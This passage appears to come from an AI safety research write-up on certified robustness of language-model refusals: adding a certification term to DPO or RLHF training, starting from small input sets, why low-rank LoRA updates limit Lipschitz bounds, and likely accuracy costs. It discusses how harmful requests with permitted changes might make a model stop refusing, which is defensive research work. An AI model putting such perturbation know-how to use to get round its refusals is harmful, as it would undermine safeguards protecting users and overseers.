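A developer could train a model to be easier to certify by adding a term to the DPO or RLHF loss, such as an upper bound on the probability that a harmful request plus any permitted change makes the model do something other than refuse. Besides tightening the bounds, this training could make the property true at points where it is false for the reference model, which may include points between token embeddings that no prompt can produce. The KL penalty need not prevent this, because it constrains the model's outputs and not its weights.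 The two networks in the example with 10x and 9x have identical outputs but very different bounds.

The starting point is a serious obstacle because, if the bounds on the reference model are vacuous, the new term gives training little guidance. Jia and colleagues addressed this by starting with a very small input set and gradually enlarging it. Using the full set from the start lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. However, they used networks with only a few layers and trained them from scratch.

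LoRA would probably be too restrictive for certified tuning. A weight matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. After an update of rank r, the largest singular value is at least as large as the (r + 1)th was before. A rank-8 update therefore cannot give a matrix a small Lipschitz bound if nine of its singular values were large. Certified tuning would probably have to change most of the weights, which takes more compute and could make the model lose some of its abilities.

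The loss of accuracy might be smaller than in image classification, because a certificate about refusals has to hold only around harmful requests. But the same weights process every other prompt, so tightening the bounds for harmful requests could reduce accuracy on the rest. Measuring this would require only a small preference-tuned model, a few harmful requests, and a short list of substitutions for each.
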